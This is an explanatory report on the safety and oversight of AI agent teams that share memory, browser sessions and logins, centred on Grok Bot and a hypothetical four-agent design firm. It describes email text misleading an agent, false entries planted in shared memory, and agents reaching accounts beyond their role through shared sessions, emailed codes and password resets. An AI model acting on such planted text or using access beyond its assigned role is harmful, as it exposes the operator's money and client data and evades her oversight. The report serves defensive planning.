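# AI agent teams that share memory, logins and context: safety and oversight

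## What these products are and what their agents share

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Some products now let one customer run several agents side by side. The agents sign in to email, bookkeeping or recruiting services, keep information from earlier tasks and pass work to one another. The clearest example is Grok Bot, which SpaceXAI launched in August 2026. SpaceXAI, an AI company that was called xAI when SpaceX bought it that February, calls an agent a "Bot".

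Shared memory, logins and context are appealing because nobody has to copy notes between chat windows or sign in again for each job. They also create a safety problem, because whatever one agent has saved, opened or signed in to can affect what another agent does days later, perhaps in an account that nobody meant it to touch. The vendor, the operator and the users share responsibility for preventing this. The vendor makes and hosts the product. The operator sets up the agents, connects their accounts and sets their rules. Users give the agents tasks, and in a small business the operator is often the main user too.

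### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its input at any moment is called its context, which includes the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any attached documents. A developer turns the model into an agent by writing a program that gives it a list of tools and runs the ones it calls.

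Suppose a user writes "file the receipt from the print shop". The program places that message in the context along with short descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, here to search the mailbox for the print shop's name. The program runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model then outputs its next request, to open an attachment. A few rounds later, it outputs a request to create an entry in the bookkeeping service. The loop stops when the model outputs an ordinary reply with no request in it. The program, not the model, accesses the mailbox, using whatever login it holds, so what an agent can access depends first on which accounts someone has connected.

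Grok Bot's agents can work in an outside service through a connector or through computer use. A connector offers named operations, such as "search mail" or "create event", and returns structured data. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing tools to a model. When no connector exists, the agent resorts to computer use, in which the program sends the model screenshots and turns the model's output into clicks and typing. *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, a developer's guide to the product, recommends connectors wherever they exist because the model doesn't have to interpret a changing web page and the work uses less of the customer's allowance.

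An agent does not automatically remember its earlier tasks. Running a task does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. When the task ends, the program sets its context aside and starts the next task with a fresh one. The program cannot put the full history into every new context, because a context has a maximum size and longer ones take more computation to process. To carry information forward, the program has to save some text and put it into a later context. It can insert a short set of facts every time, or search a larger store and insert only the entries that seem relevant to the task.

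Either way, the model receives the stored entry as text alongside other text. If the entry is wrong, the model has no recollection of the original event to check it against, only the entry and any label the program attached about where it came from.

According to xAI's *Create and manage Bots*, a Grok Bot's memory holds preferences, important facts, summaries and a dated log of its work with the user. The software saves entries without asking first, and some saves never appear in the chat. Memory also holds the operator's lasting rules. Personal Bots once had a description field for their job, but xAI has removed it. Operators now state a Bot's role and limits in a chat message and ask the Bot to remember them. A rule such as "never email a client without asking" is therefore stored alongside notes such as somebody's time zone. xAI advises operators to back such limits with approval settings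 and not to rely on memory alone.

### Four things that agents can share

"Shared memory" in the strict sense is stored information that more than one agent can retrieve in later tasks. It lets one agent change what another will later have in its context without sending it a message. Grok Bot has little shared memory. Each Bot has its own memory, and the Bots share only a few facts about the user, such as name and time zone. The user can correct a shared fact through any Bot, but has to ask the Bot that saved it to remove it completely. Deleting that Bot also erases the shared facts it saved.

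Anthropic divides memory differently in Claude Tag, a product in public beta that works in a company's chat channels. According to *What Claude Tag remembers*, memory belongs to the channel and not to any person. What Claude saves in a public channel is available across the whole workspace, while notes from a private channel stay in that channel's own store. An agent that "remembers" may therefore have its own memory in one product and share a company-wide memory in another.

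A shared computer passes on access as well as information. When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request so it can act in the account without asking for the password again. This signed-in state is called a session, and any agent that uses the browser can use it. An agent on the shared computer can also open, change or delete files that another agent is relying on, and run command-line programs with credentials that someone stored there for a different job.

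One agent can set another to work by sending it a message. In Grok Bot, a message wakes the receiving Bot, which handles the request and can reply later. A message that passes on a task with some of its context is a handoff. The receiving agent sees the sender's account but may never see the email or spreadsheet behind it, so the sender passes on any omission or mistake along with the request.

Agents can also share saved procedures, which set out the steps for a recurring task, its decision rules and the points at which to stop. A procedure that one agent helped to write can govern how all the others do the task. In Grok Bot these procedures are called skills, and an example in Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* includes the rule that contact with customers always requires approval. If someone drops that rule while revising the skill, it changes the behaviour of every Bot that uses the skill.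 Tools can spread in a similar way, because a Bot can add an MCP server by running a command on its computer, and the server's tools then become available to the user's other Bots.

In practice, information passes between these channels. A Bot with private memory can still write its notes to a file in the common workspace, where every other Bot can open it. Cursor's *Grok Bot* states that what a Bot has learned stays separate, while files, browser sessions and handoffs move context between Bots. An operator therefore can't assume that separate memories keep client information with one agent, since in Grok Bot it can reach other agents by at least these three routes.

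### How Grok Bot is built

Grok Bot runs in the cloud of Cursor, a company known for its coding editor. According to xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, each user gets one persistent virtual machine, a computer made in software with its own kernel and memory, and all of that user's Bots run on it. The app on a laptop or phone only shows the chat, the results and the requests for approval. Users are separated from each other at the hardware level, but one user's Bots are not, because Bots "isolate personalities and workspaces, not compute", as xAI puts it.

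xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, in a version of 12 November 2026, states that every Grok Bot on an account uses the same computer, with the same files, browser cookies and command-line credentials. It tells users not to put a credential there if another of their Bots should not be able to use it. xAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents*, a post from September 2026, states that each Bot has its own computer. The documentation is the better authority because it is more recent and is written for people configuring the system, and *A deep dive into Grok Bot* describes the same arrangement. An operator who relied on the September post could reasonably but wrongly conclude that using a second Bot would keep a sensitive login away from the first.

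Each Bot has its own screen, so several Bots can click through different websites at the same time, though each can run only one such task at once. xAI warns that the screens are work surfaces and not security boundaries. The user can open a Bot's screen, watch it and take control.

Bots start with no outside access and gain it in two ways. One is by logging in to ordinary websites. The software fills in a login from Vault, Grok Bot's own store for passwords and cards. If the login is not there, it tries a connected password manager such as 1Password, and if that fails, it shows the user a form. The Bot does not see the password in any of these cases. A person has to complete some steps, including single sign-on, passkeys, bank-card checks and any CAPTCHA the Bot could not solve. The session then stays in the browser for later tasks and for the user's other Bots.

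Connected apps such as Gmail, Slack or Notion work differently. The user authorises the app once, and Cursor keeps the access token, a digital key issued by the service, on its own servers. The Bots call the app's operations without receiving the token. This protects the token from being copied, but it doesn't limit which Bots can use the app, because xAI makes every connected app available to every Bot on the account.

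An account can hold roughly 50 Bots. xAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), described staff who run several in parallel, with a "chief of staff" Bot above specialists for the inbox, expenses, recruiting, bug fixes or operations. xAI has since made this arrangement a feature, and users can now name a primary Bot that coordinates the rest and checks in with the user unprompted. xAI's November 2026 overview, *Grok Bot*, shows the primary Bot answering for all the others when a user asks what is new. It also describes a campaign in which one Bot collects the week's numbers, another drafts from them and a third checks the draft before the user sees it.

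The Bots can do this work in a group chat of two to six, or by writing to each other directly. According to xAI's *Message and collaborate*, a Bot in a group can also message a Bot outside it, and that exchange appears in the two Bots' own chats, not in the group. Requests for approval, requests for logins and drafts of emails do not appear in groups either, so a supervisor who follows only the group chat will miss much of the activity. The product has no switch to stop Bots from messaging one another. The user can tell them not to and ask each to remember it, but the restriction is then stored as an entry in memory.

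Teaching by demonstration has changed since the launch. In August the company described a Bot that watches a user do a job, saves the workflow as a routine and runs it alone the next time. The current design separates creating a skill from running it in a routine. Cursor says the user records a browser task of up to ten minutes, and the software turns the recording into a draft skill. The user is then supposed to add decision rules, instructions for handling failures and limits on what needs approval, and to test the skill on harmless input. Only after that should a routine run it, on a schedule or in response to an event such as a Slack message. Skills are available to all of a user's Bots, while a routine belongs to one. The separation seems an improvement, since a recording captures what a person clicked but not what they would have done if an invoice had been wrong. However, these steps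 are advised, not enforced. The launch post quotes, apparently with approval, a salesperson who showed a Bot a workflow once and now lets it run without reviewing the results.

The designers report that when they placed the Bot's computer beside the conversation, users supervised it more the more prominent it was. They wanted less supervision than that, so they chose a small icon that changes colour while the computer is active, from which users can open a preview or take full control. They also considered dashboards, assignment boards and explicit handoff controls, but left them out because each gave the user more coordinating to do. This is a sensible choice for a product meant for delegating work, but by default users see less of what the agents do than the system could show, and an operator who needs closer oversight has to arrange for it.

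The product is still changing quickly, so an assessment of the August version would now be out of date. It left beta with version 1.0 in November 2026. The Bots have gained an email address, which all of a user's Bots share, and they can now phone businesses in the United States and pay in several ways. The vendor's name now appears as SpaceXSI in xAI's list of announcements.

### Teams of agents and single agents with memory

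One of the additions is Team Bots, which the company announced on 28 September 2026. One member of an organisation sets up a Team Bot and shares it with colleagues, so an agent is not always private to a single customer. In a colleague's private chat, the bot usually works on that colleague's computer and asks before using their connected accounts. In a Slack channel or group chat, it has one computer of its own. The owner can add apps, files and secrets to the bot, and these are available in every colleague's chat.

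| Arrangement | Agents and people | What is shared | How it signs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Bots | One user, up to about 50 agents | One computer with its files and sessions, connected apps, skills, a few facts about the user | The user's saved logins, and apps the user has authorised |
| Team Bot, private chat | One agent, many users, each with a private chat | Apps, files and secrets from the owner or a Manager; lessons for the team that one of them has approved | The user's own connected accounts, after asking, plus anything the owner or a Manager has added |
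| Team Bot, channel or group chat | One agent, several users in one conversation | The same additions, the conversation, and a computer that belongs to the Bot | Apps and secrets that the owner or a Manager has added |

Personal Bots are a team of agents with different roles that act through one set of accounts. A Team Bot is a single agent with memory that a team of people uses. From Anthropic's description, Claude Tag looks closer to a Team Bot, because it is a single assistant whose notes are tied to the channel. The two types carry different risks, and a firm that runs both faces both. When one user has several agents, the expenses agent may end up acting in the recruiting agent's accounts. An agent shared by several users may repeat what one colleague told it when answering another.

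Anyone comparing Grok Bot with OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Claude Duet, Meta's Muse or Google's Gemini Spark can check each vendor's current documentation for answers to the same questions. Can one customer run more than one agent at a time? If so, do the agents use one browser or several, and does an account the customer connects for one become available to the rest? If there is only one agent, whose conversations feed its memory? Launch announcements are a poor source for these answers, as the confusion over Grok Bot's computers shows, and readers can't infer them from words like "teammate" and "assistant" either.

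### A design firm with four agents

In a hypothetical example, the studio manager of a twelve-person design firm sets up four personal Bots under her own account to help with office work. This makes her the operator and, most days, the user. One Bot coordinates three specialists, as in SpaceXAI's launch post.

| Agent | Job | Accounts it is meant to use |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Takes requests, assigns them, reports back | None |
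| Inbox | Sorts client mail, drafts replies, arranges meetings | Client mailbox; booking calendar |
| Expenses | Collects receipts, records costs, prepares payments | Bookkeeping service; company card account |
| Recruiting | Tracks applicants, schedules interviews | Applicant database; job-board account |

That makes six accounts, each intended for only one agent. All four agents run under the manager's account, so they work on the same computer. If four employees had each set up one agent under their own account, the firm would have four computers separated by hardware, and the agents could not simply access one another's files.

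An ordinary workday can involve all four kinds of sharing. An applicant writes to the client mailbox by mistake. She asks to move her interview and attaches a train ticket for reimbursement. The inbox agent saves the ticket to the common workspace and messages the recruiting agent about the interview. The recruiting agent changes the time in the applicant database, using a session that is still open from when the manager signed in last month. The expenses agent opens the ticket from the workspace and records it by following a skill that the manager taught by demonstration in September. All the agents use the manager's time zone because one of them once saved it as a fact for the others. At five o'clock the coordinator sends the manager a three-line summary.

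The applicant gets her answer the same day, and nobody at the firm has to forward anything. But the manager's table of what each agent should use is only part of her instructions to them, and the computer doesn't enforce it. If she opens a session for one agent, all four can use it, including the coordinator, which was supposed to have no accounts.

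## Deciding whether the agents should share at all

The studio manager could have given all the office work to one agent, to several agents that keep their notes to themselves, or to several that share some or all of their memory. Choosing among these options means deciding how many agents to run and what they may retrieve from one another. Vendors tend to bundle these two decisions, but an experiment in which a team outperforms a single agent doesn't show that the team needs shared memory. A firm can also have good reasons to run separate agents even where one would do the work just as well.

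### The case for sharing

Asana, which sells work-management software, makes the fullest case for sharing, and its argument is mainly about corrections. In an example from Asana's *How AI Teammates Build Memory* (2026), a colleague tells an agent to copy a certain reviewer on every data-model task. If the agent keeps that lesson for her alone, the next colleague has to correct it again. *AI agents are learning on the job* (2026), a VentureBeat article that sets out the argument, says that without a shared store, each team member ends up training a different version of the same agent. The Executive Brief's *Asana says agent fixes must transfer team-wide* summarises the company's remedy, which is to apply any team member's correction to everyone on the team. Arnab Bose, Asana's chief product officer, goes further in an interview that Anthropic published, arguing that giving each person an independent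 assistant leaves a company more fragmented than before.

Slack also recommends keeping channels public unless there is a specific reason to close them, because this gives agents more to draw on, according to Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*. Karthik Ranganathan, who runs the database company Yugabyte, complains in SiliconANGLE's *agentic artificial intelligence needs shared memory* (2026) that agents pass on their results without the reasoning behind them, so the next agent has to reconstruct that reasoning.

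The three companies describe a real problem, though all of them sell something that works better with shared context. If the manager tells only the inbox agent that the studio closes on Fridays in December, the recruiting agent will keep booking interviews for those days.

It is harder to establish how much sharing helps. The statistics in *AI agents are learning on the job* come from Asana's own research, which found that 75% of knowledge workers used AI at work but only 5% of companies reported productivity gains. Many factors besides missing memory could explain that gap.

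Experiments give better evidence. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that depended on one another, giving them either a shared memory store or private ones. It used the same interface in both conditions and ran the test in two separate implementations. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded jointly in 49 of 50 trials in one implementation and 47 of 50 in the other when they shared a store, and never when their stores were private. Claude Sonnet 5 agents succeeded in only 0 and 1 of 50 with a shared store, mostly because the partner never wrote anything in it. Astra's results also depended on a single clause of wording. Nearly every agent checked the store again after its partner's first entry when the clause was included, but none of 100 did without it.

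So connecting agents to a shared memory doesn't help by itself. One agent has to write the useful entry, and another has to check the memory after the entry appears. The researchers also chose tasks that required cooperation, so their result shows that sharing can be indispensable, but not how much office work requires cooperation.

Sharing everything has its own drawbacks. In *Learning to Share* (2026), three agent teams worked on the same problem in parallel, and a trained controller decided after each step whether to add it to a common memory. This improved the results and greatly shortened the running time. In a variant that added every step, the context grew without limit. Saving successful procedures for later tasks brought a more modest gain of about 5% on two benchmarks by Microsoft's own measurement, according to Shivam in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable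 knowledge*.

### One wrong fact, many agents

A shared memory store spreads mistakes the same way it spreads corrections. Asana describes an agent that formats a report unexpectedly because it learned a preference from a different colleague's feedback the week before. The company lets users inspect and delete such entries, and an agent can retrieve only what the person who started the task may see. That limit guards against leaks, but a mistaken instruction can still reach everyone entitled to read it.

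Team Memory, which the Chinese technology company Tencent released in beta in August 2026, illustrates the same difficulty. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a common hub from which the operator equips each agent with what its role needs. The hub holds distilled chat history, procedures taken from completed work, documents turned into linked pages, and an index of the team's code. An item's owner can keep it private, open it to the team, restrict it to certain users, roles or agents, or equip one particular agent with it. Items are private by default, so somebody has to decide to share them.

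Practitioners raised objections within hours of the launch. Blake Murphy pointed out on X that a wrong fact, written once, now reaches every teammate's agent, and he asked how the product handles correction and expiry. Austin Green asked whose memory takes precedence when two teammates' agents write contradictory facts about the same software. He added that an outdated entry reaches people who never saw the session that produced it. Virgil Maro raised the prior question of what the agents should never write down.

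Tencent's documentation described an owner, versions and a status for each item. Kerner found no procedure in it for correcting or retiring a fact that other agents had already used, or for settling a contradiction. Tencent Cloud's press release *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), published six days after his article, promotes the product to development teams and to one-person companies with several agents. It describes review, permissions and a record of each item's source, version and use, but doesn't explain how to settle conflicts between facts. The record of use could help an operator find which agents had retrieved a bad entry. The operator would still have to discover that the entry was bad, and then repair whatever the agents had done with it.

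Tencent reports that accuracy on its own benchmark rose from 48% to 76% when it added a "persona" layer, a stable description of who a user is and how that person works. The benchmark tests whether an agent still applies this description after long use, so the result concerns memory of one user's habits and provides no evidence about sharing between agents or colleagues.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four ways a shared memory store fails: information reaches an agent that has no right to it, outdated facts spread, contradictions persist, and the record of where an entry came from is lost. An outsider may also plant a false entry.

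Outdated facts can do more harm than having no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only ever added entries and one that gave the latest entry precedence both scored 0.21, while an agent without memory scored 0.31. The test was of each agent's own memory, but a shared store would pass the same outdated entries to agents that didn't write them.

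Models also tend to go along with other agents' errors. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), all 13 models tested made more mistakes under the influence of other agents. The effect faded for some models. GPT-5's "reality shift rate", which measures how far the group moved its answers, was 31% in the short term and under 2% in the long term. This fading helps less if an agent has already saved the group's mistake to shared memory, because the mistake can come back in a later task.

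Kerner also cites a June 2026 survey in which 57% of enterprises had traced a confidently wrong answer to missing or inconsistent context. Both sides can use that number, since missing context is a reason to share more and inconsistent context is a reason to be careful about what is shared.

### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. It kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the computing budgets. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned subtasks and checked the results. Decentralised teams debated as peers, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some messages between peers. Independent agents never communicated, and the program simply joined their outputs.

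The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a centralised team or a set of independent agents did the work.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
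| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

Decentralised teams did better than single agents on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%, but this average hides important differences between them.

Records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. In financial analysis, one agent could read the regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations, and the orchestrator combined what they found. In the planning game, which required crafting an object in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages about this work.

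Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They offer this as a practical rule, but the interaction behind it was no longer significant in their stricter statistical tests. They tested models from 2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. If the rule holds, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve.

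The paper's "error amplification" factor estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, judging by the text the agents produced along the way. It was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, against 1 for a single agent. This does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks. The ratio of failure rates was only between about 1.1 and 1.3. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks on average, while single agents failed 53%.

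Checking seems to help. With an orchestrator, agents left out previously established facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. But researchers can easily mismeasure the spread of errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) discusses an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and the booking agent had the wrong destination in its instructions. The automated judge counted an agent's report of a teammate's error as the agent's own error, so a team that caught the mistake could score worse for mentioning it.

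None of those six benchmarks involved a user. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company in about 7,950 simulated conversations. In the agent team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. All three ran on the same model and shared a limit on the text they could generate.

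The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 model-and-domain combinations that met the study's basic validity checks, and tied in the other. The weighted average loss was 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). Yang and Shi found that a policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. Compared with the single agent, the team more often ran out of budget or did nothing. Where they removed the budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

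This is strong evidence against the particular team tested. Its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the tools it was planning to use, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. They also used smaller models, and in one combination, changing the simulated customer turned the result into a 10-point gain for the team. A better-designed team might well do better. Still, other studies Yang and Shi review often find that a single agent does as well or better with an equal computing budget, so it seems right to start with one agent and expect a proposed team to show results on the kind of work it will do.

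In all these comparisons, several agents work on one task. None tests an arrangement like the design firm's, where four agents have different jobs and may keep their notes for months. The manager's best reason for having separate agents is to keep client mail, money and applicants' details apart.

### The design firm, pair by pair

For each pair of agents, the manager can write down what the receiving agent needs for its job, then ask what would happen if that information were wrong or reached someone who shouldn't have it. An entry should go into shared memory only if the receiving agent needs it repeatedly, an error would be noticed before it did lasting damage, and everyone who sees that agent's work is allowed to see the entry. Information needed only once can be sent in a message. If a mistake would be serious, the agent should check the original record every time.

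| Agents | Information needed | Harm if it is wrong | Harm if it leaks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox and expenses | Receipts and invoices that arrive by email | A false invoice enters the books | Small for a receipt, serious for other client mail | Pass the attachment only |
| Inbox and recruiting | Messages from applicants; free interview times | Someone misses an interview | A client learns who has applied | Pass the message; send free times without names |
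| Expenses and recruiting | Applicant's name, travel date and agreed limit | The firm pays the wrong person | Interview notes end up with the accounts | Pass these details for each claim; the manager confirms |
| Coordinator and each specialist | Assignments, deadlines and whether the work is done | The manager gets a false report | One summary combines clients, money and applicants | Pass the status, leave out the content |
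| All four | Time zone, office address, closing days | Appointments go wrong across the firm | Almost none | Share |

Only the time zone, in the last row, belongs in shared memory. A wrong time zone would mislead all four agents at once, as Murphy feared, but the manager would find out when an applicant turned up an hour early, and could correct it in a minute. A supplier's bank details don't belong there, because a wrong account number might go unnoticed until the money had gone. The expenses agent should take the number from the bookkeeping service each time.

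Asana's argument is weaker here than in a large company. It applies when several people correct the same agent, or several agents do the same job. At the design firm, one manager corrects all four agents and each agent does a different job, so a lesson about filing receipts is little use to the recruiting agent. If her colleagues start using the agents too, she should go through the table again.

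The manager also has to consider whether the product can enforce her decisions. On a single Grok Bot account it can't, because the agents share a computer. The recruiting agent is the best one to separate, since it holds sensitive information and needs little from the others. If the colleague who handles hiring sets it up under his own account, it will run on a different computer. Someone will then have to forward the occasional misdirected email or travel claim, but that seems like little extra work in a twelve-person firm. She could also do without the coordinator. It holds nothing the specialists need, and she would only have to read two short reports from her remaining agents instead of one.

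## Giving agents accounts and logins

The studio manager's four agents need access to six accounts before they can do any work. The method she uses to grant access to each account determines what the website can detect about the agent, how much of the account the agent can use, and how she can revoke its access. She will probably need more than one method, since a mail service and a job board rarely offer the same options.

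### Four ways into an account

The simplest method is to let the agent sign in with the user's own password. The website then treats the agent as her and allows it everything she can do there. It may still detect an unfamiliar internet address. Grok Bot's computers reach the web through addresses that all its customers share, and some websites flag these data-centre addresses, according to xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*. If the user routes the traffic through her own desktop, the website sees her office's address instead. To stop the agent from using the password, she has to change it, and any colleague who shares the login then needs the new one.

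If a browser is left signed in, the agent can use the account without the password, and the website treats it as the user. A session gives slightly less power than a password, because many sites require the current password to set a new one. To withdraw access, the operator signs out on the computer that holds the session. In Grok Bot, deleting the agent isn't enough, because the browser sessions remain.

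Changing an account's password may not cut off an agent that is already logged in. In a forum post, *Unable to Remotely Sign Out All Antigravity Sessions*, a user of Google's coding tool reports changing the password, revoking the tool's access and still finding no way to end its existing sessions remotely. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but an operator can easily run the same test before giving an agent an account.

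A connected app uses an access token that tells the service which app is making a request. Google, for example, identifies Grok Bot's connectors as "Grok", and a company's Google administrator can approve or block them. The Slack connector, however, posts under the user's name, so other people may not be able to tell its posts from the user's own.

A token can give an agent less than full access to an account. Grok Bot's connector for Power BI, Microsoft's reporting service, is read-only. The Gmail connector can search, read, draft and send, so an operator who wants an agent only to sort mail has to prevent sending another way. The operator can revoke a token in the service without changing the password. However, xAI warns that an agent can still use a service's website after its app is blocked. Blocking the website requires network controls that only Enterprise customers get.

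The last method is to give the agent an account of its own. The manager could add a user called "Expenses agent" to the bookkeeping service and let it enter bills but not pay them. The service would record its entries under that name, and she could disable the account without affecting her own login. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* recommends such accounts wherever a service supports them. They take longer to set up, and the service may charge for another user.

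Grok Bots can also sign up for services themselves, using the email address they share. Any of them can read the verification emails, so an account that one Bot opens this way isn't private to it.

### What four agents and six logins add up to

An agent's effective access is everything it can reach, whether or not the operator intended it. The manager intended one agent to use each of the six accounts, which makes six agent-account pairs. But every Bot can use any login on the shared computer, as xAI warned in the launch note for Grok Bot. With four agents and six logins, there are 24 pairs, including 18 that she didn't intend.

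An email to the client mailbox could contain text that misleads the inbox agent into acting against the firm. With the access she intended, the agent could do damage only in the mailbox and the booking calendar. On the shared computer, it can also open the bookkeeping service, the company card account, the applicant database and the job board.

The count changes if she rearranges the agents:

| Arrangement | Agent-account pairs | Accounts a misled inbox agent can reach | Cost in convenience |
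|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents on one computer | 4 × 6 = 24 | 6 | None |
| The same without the coordinator | 3 × 6 = 18 | 6 | The manager reads three reports |
| Recruiting agent under a colleague's customer account | (3 × 4) + 2 = 14 | 4 | Someone forwards stray applications and travel claims |
| A computer for each agent, one customer account | (4 × 2) + 4 = 12 | 2 | The agents send each other files |
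| Each specialist under a different person's customer account, no coordinator | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 | Someone forwards every receipt, and three people supervise |
| One agent that does everything | 1 × 6 = 6 | 6 | None |

The fourth row applies if the mailbox and calendar are connected apps and the other four accounts are browser sessions. Separate computers would keep the sessions apart, but all four agents could still use the two apps if the product shares apps across the customer account. Grok Bot shares apps this way, but it doesn't offer the arrangement in the fourth row.

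The total number of agent-account pairs can be misleading. A single agent with all six logins makes only six pairs, the same as the manager's original plan, yet one bad email could affect all six accounts. Removing the coordinator cuts the total from 24 to 18, but the inbox agent can still reach every account. It is more useful to count how many accounts each agent can reach and consider how much harm it could do in each, since misuse of a card account is worse than misuse of a calendar.

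Moving the recruiting agent to a colleague's customer account and dropping the coordinator would leave ten pairs. The manager could also ask whoever does the books to run the expenses agent. That person probably has the bookkeeping login already, so the firm would mainly have to pay for another user on its plan and keep forwarding receipts. This seems worthwhile to keep client email away from the company card. But the separation lasts only while everyone respects it. If the manager opens the applicant database through the browser on her agents' computer and forgets to sign out, her agents regain access to it.

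Even the lower figures can be too low, because access to a mailbox can give access to other accounts. A Grok Bot can read one-time codes that websites email to a connected Gmail or Outlook account. Many sites also email password-reset links. If the firm registered its bookkeeping service to the client mailbox, an inbox agent with two accounts may be able to get into a third. The manager should register the other accounts to an address that none of the agents can read.

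### How 1Password for Agents fills in a password

On 22 October 2026 the password-manager company 1Password announced 1Password for Agents, which lets an agent sign in without receiving the password. The launch partners named by 1Password (2026) include Grok Bot, Meta's Muse, Anthropic's Claude Duet and OpenAI's dots. If the expenses agent needs the bookkeeping service, the process runs like this:

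1. The agent reaches the sign-in page. Grok Bot finds no login for the site in Vault, its own password store, so it shows the manager a card naming the website.
2. The agent's software proves its identity to 1Password with a digital key. On her own device, 1Password shows her which login the agent wants and why.
3. She chooses the login and approves the request, or denies it.
4. 1Password puts the password or one-time code directly into the form in the agent's browser.
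5. Once the website accepts the login, 1Password removes the password, and the agent learns only that the sign-in worked.

The password is briefly on a page that the agent's program could read. A support article on the Claude integration for Mac, which came out in July, explains how 1Password handles this. Claude stops reading the page until 1Password has submitted the form and reported the result. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the form before Claude resumes reading. 1Password also fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with it, so it doesn't give the login to a lookalike page. The agent can attach a reason to its request, but 1Password treats that reason as an untrusted claim, and the person still has to approve the request.

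Grok Bot's browser runs in the cloud, not on the user's Mac, so some details of Claude's Mac integration may not apply to it. Approvals, for example, last for different periods. Claude on a Mac needs a new approval for every session, and 1Password discards its copy of the login after nine hours at most. In Grok Bot, a login that the user has shared stays available in later chats until 1Password stops allowing it. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over to your preferred* reported the per-session rule as if it applied to all the partners, but 1Password says the frequency of approval may vary by integration.

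The Grok Bot integration is also still a poor fit for small firms. As of November 2026, it worked only with personal and family 1Password accounts and offered only logins from the user's private vault. A firm that keeps its passwords in a shared vault would have to move or copy them into one employee's private vault, making it harder to track who has them.

1Password does not fill in payment cards for Grok Bot either. Users can save a card in Vault, but Vault protects cards less well than passwords. In the app's own chats, the Bot can see the card's number and security code, and it can pay without a separate approval each time. xAI advises users who want to approve every payment not to save a card.

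### What the agent can do once it is in

Hiding the password is still worthwhile, because an agent that never receives it can't repeat it in a chat, save it to memory or give it to someone who plants a request for it in an email. But hiding it doesn't control what the agent does after signing in. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and leaves it to the agent product's safeguards. Engadget gives the examples of an agent ordering the wrong product or booking a holiday that the user can't cancel.

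The gap is wider on a shared computer. Suppose the manager approves the bookkeeping login for the expenses agent on Monday, and the browser keeps the session. On Tuesday the inbox agent opens the bookkeeping service and finds it already signed in. It doesn't need to ask 1Password for the login, so the manager sees no request. Her approval for one agent has given all four access. 1Password for Agents therefore leaves the count of 24 unchanged.

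Aashish Tripathi, 1Password's chief product officer, said at the launch that an agent should do its job without permanent access to everything behind the account. Filling in the password invisibly doesn't achieve that. ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks* quotes a better argument from the company: "authority shouldn't be decided once at login and then trusted all day". 1Password sells a product that does this for cloud systems and databases, granting permissions for one task and removing the account afterwards, SecurityBrief US reports. Office services such as job boards rarely offer anything comparable, so the operator has to sign out by hand.

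After being signed out of a site, Grok Bot may sign back in if the login is still in Vault, because it checks there first when it reaches a sign-in page. xAI's checklist for removing access covers routines, websites, connected apps and files but leaves out saved logins. An operator should add those to the list, along with any she has shared through 1Password.

The password manager needs protection too, since it gives access to every account whose login it stores. In an advisory on AI-assisted browsing, 1Password recommends turning off the setting that lets an unlocked browser extension sign in to 1Password.com automatically.

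### Borrowed and separate identities

When Grok Bot launched, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) said buyers needed to know which identity a bot uses and how to revoke its access. xAI's *Grok Bot security* has since explained that a Bot "has no identity or credentials of its own". It therefore signs in as its user, although a connector managed by a company's administrators may use a team or service account.

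SpaceXAI presents borrowing as a safety feature because a Bot can never have more access than its owner, every action can be traced to a named employee, and the company has no extra machine accounts to maintain. These are advantages, particularly in a large organisation where people forget which machine accounts exist. They help the design firm less. The manager can get into everything, so limiting her agents to her access restricts them very little. And if a supplier's bank details change, the bookkeeping service will record that she changed them, even though any of her agents could have done it.

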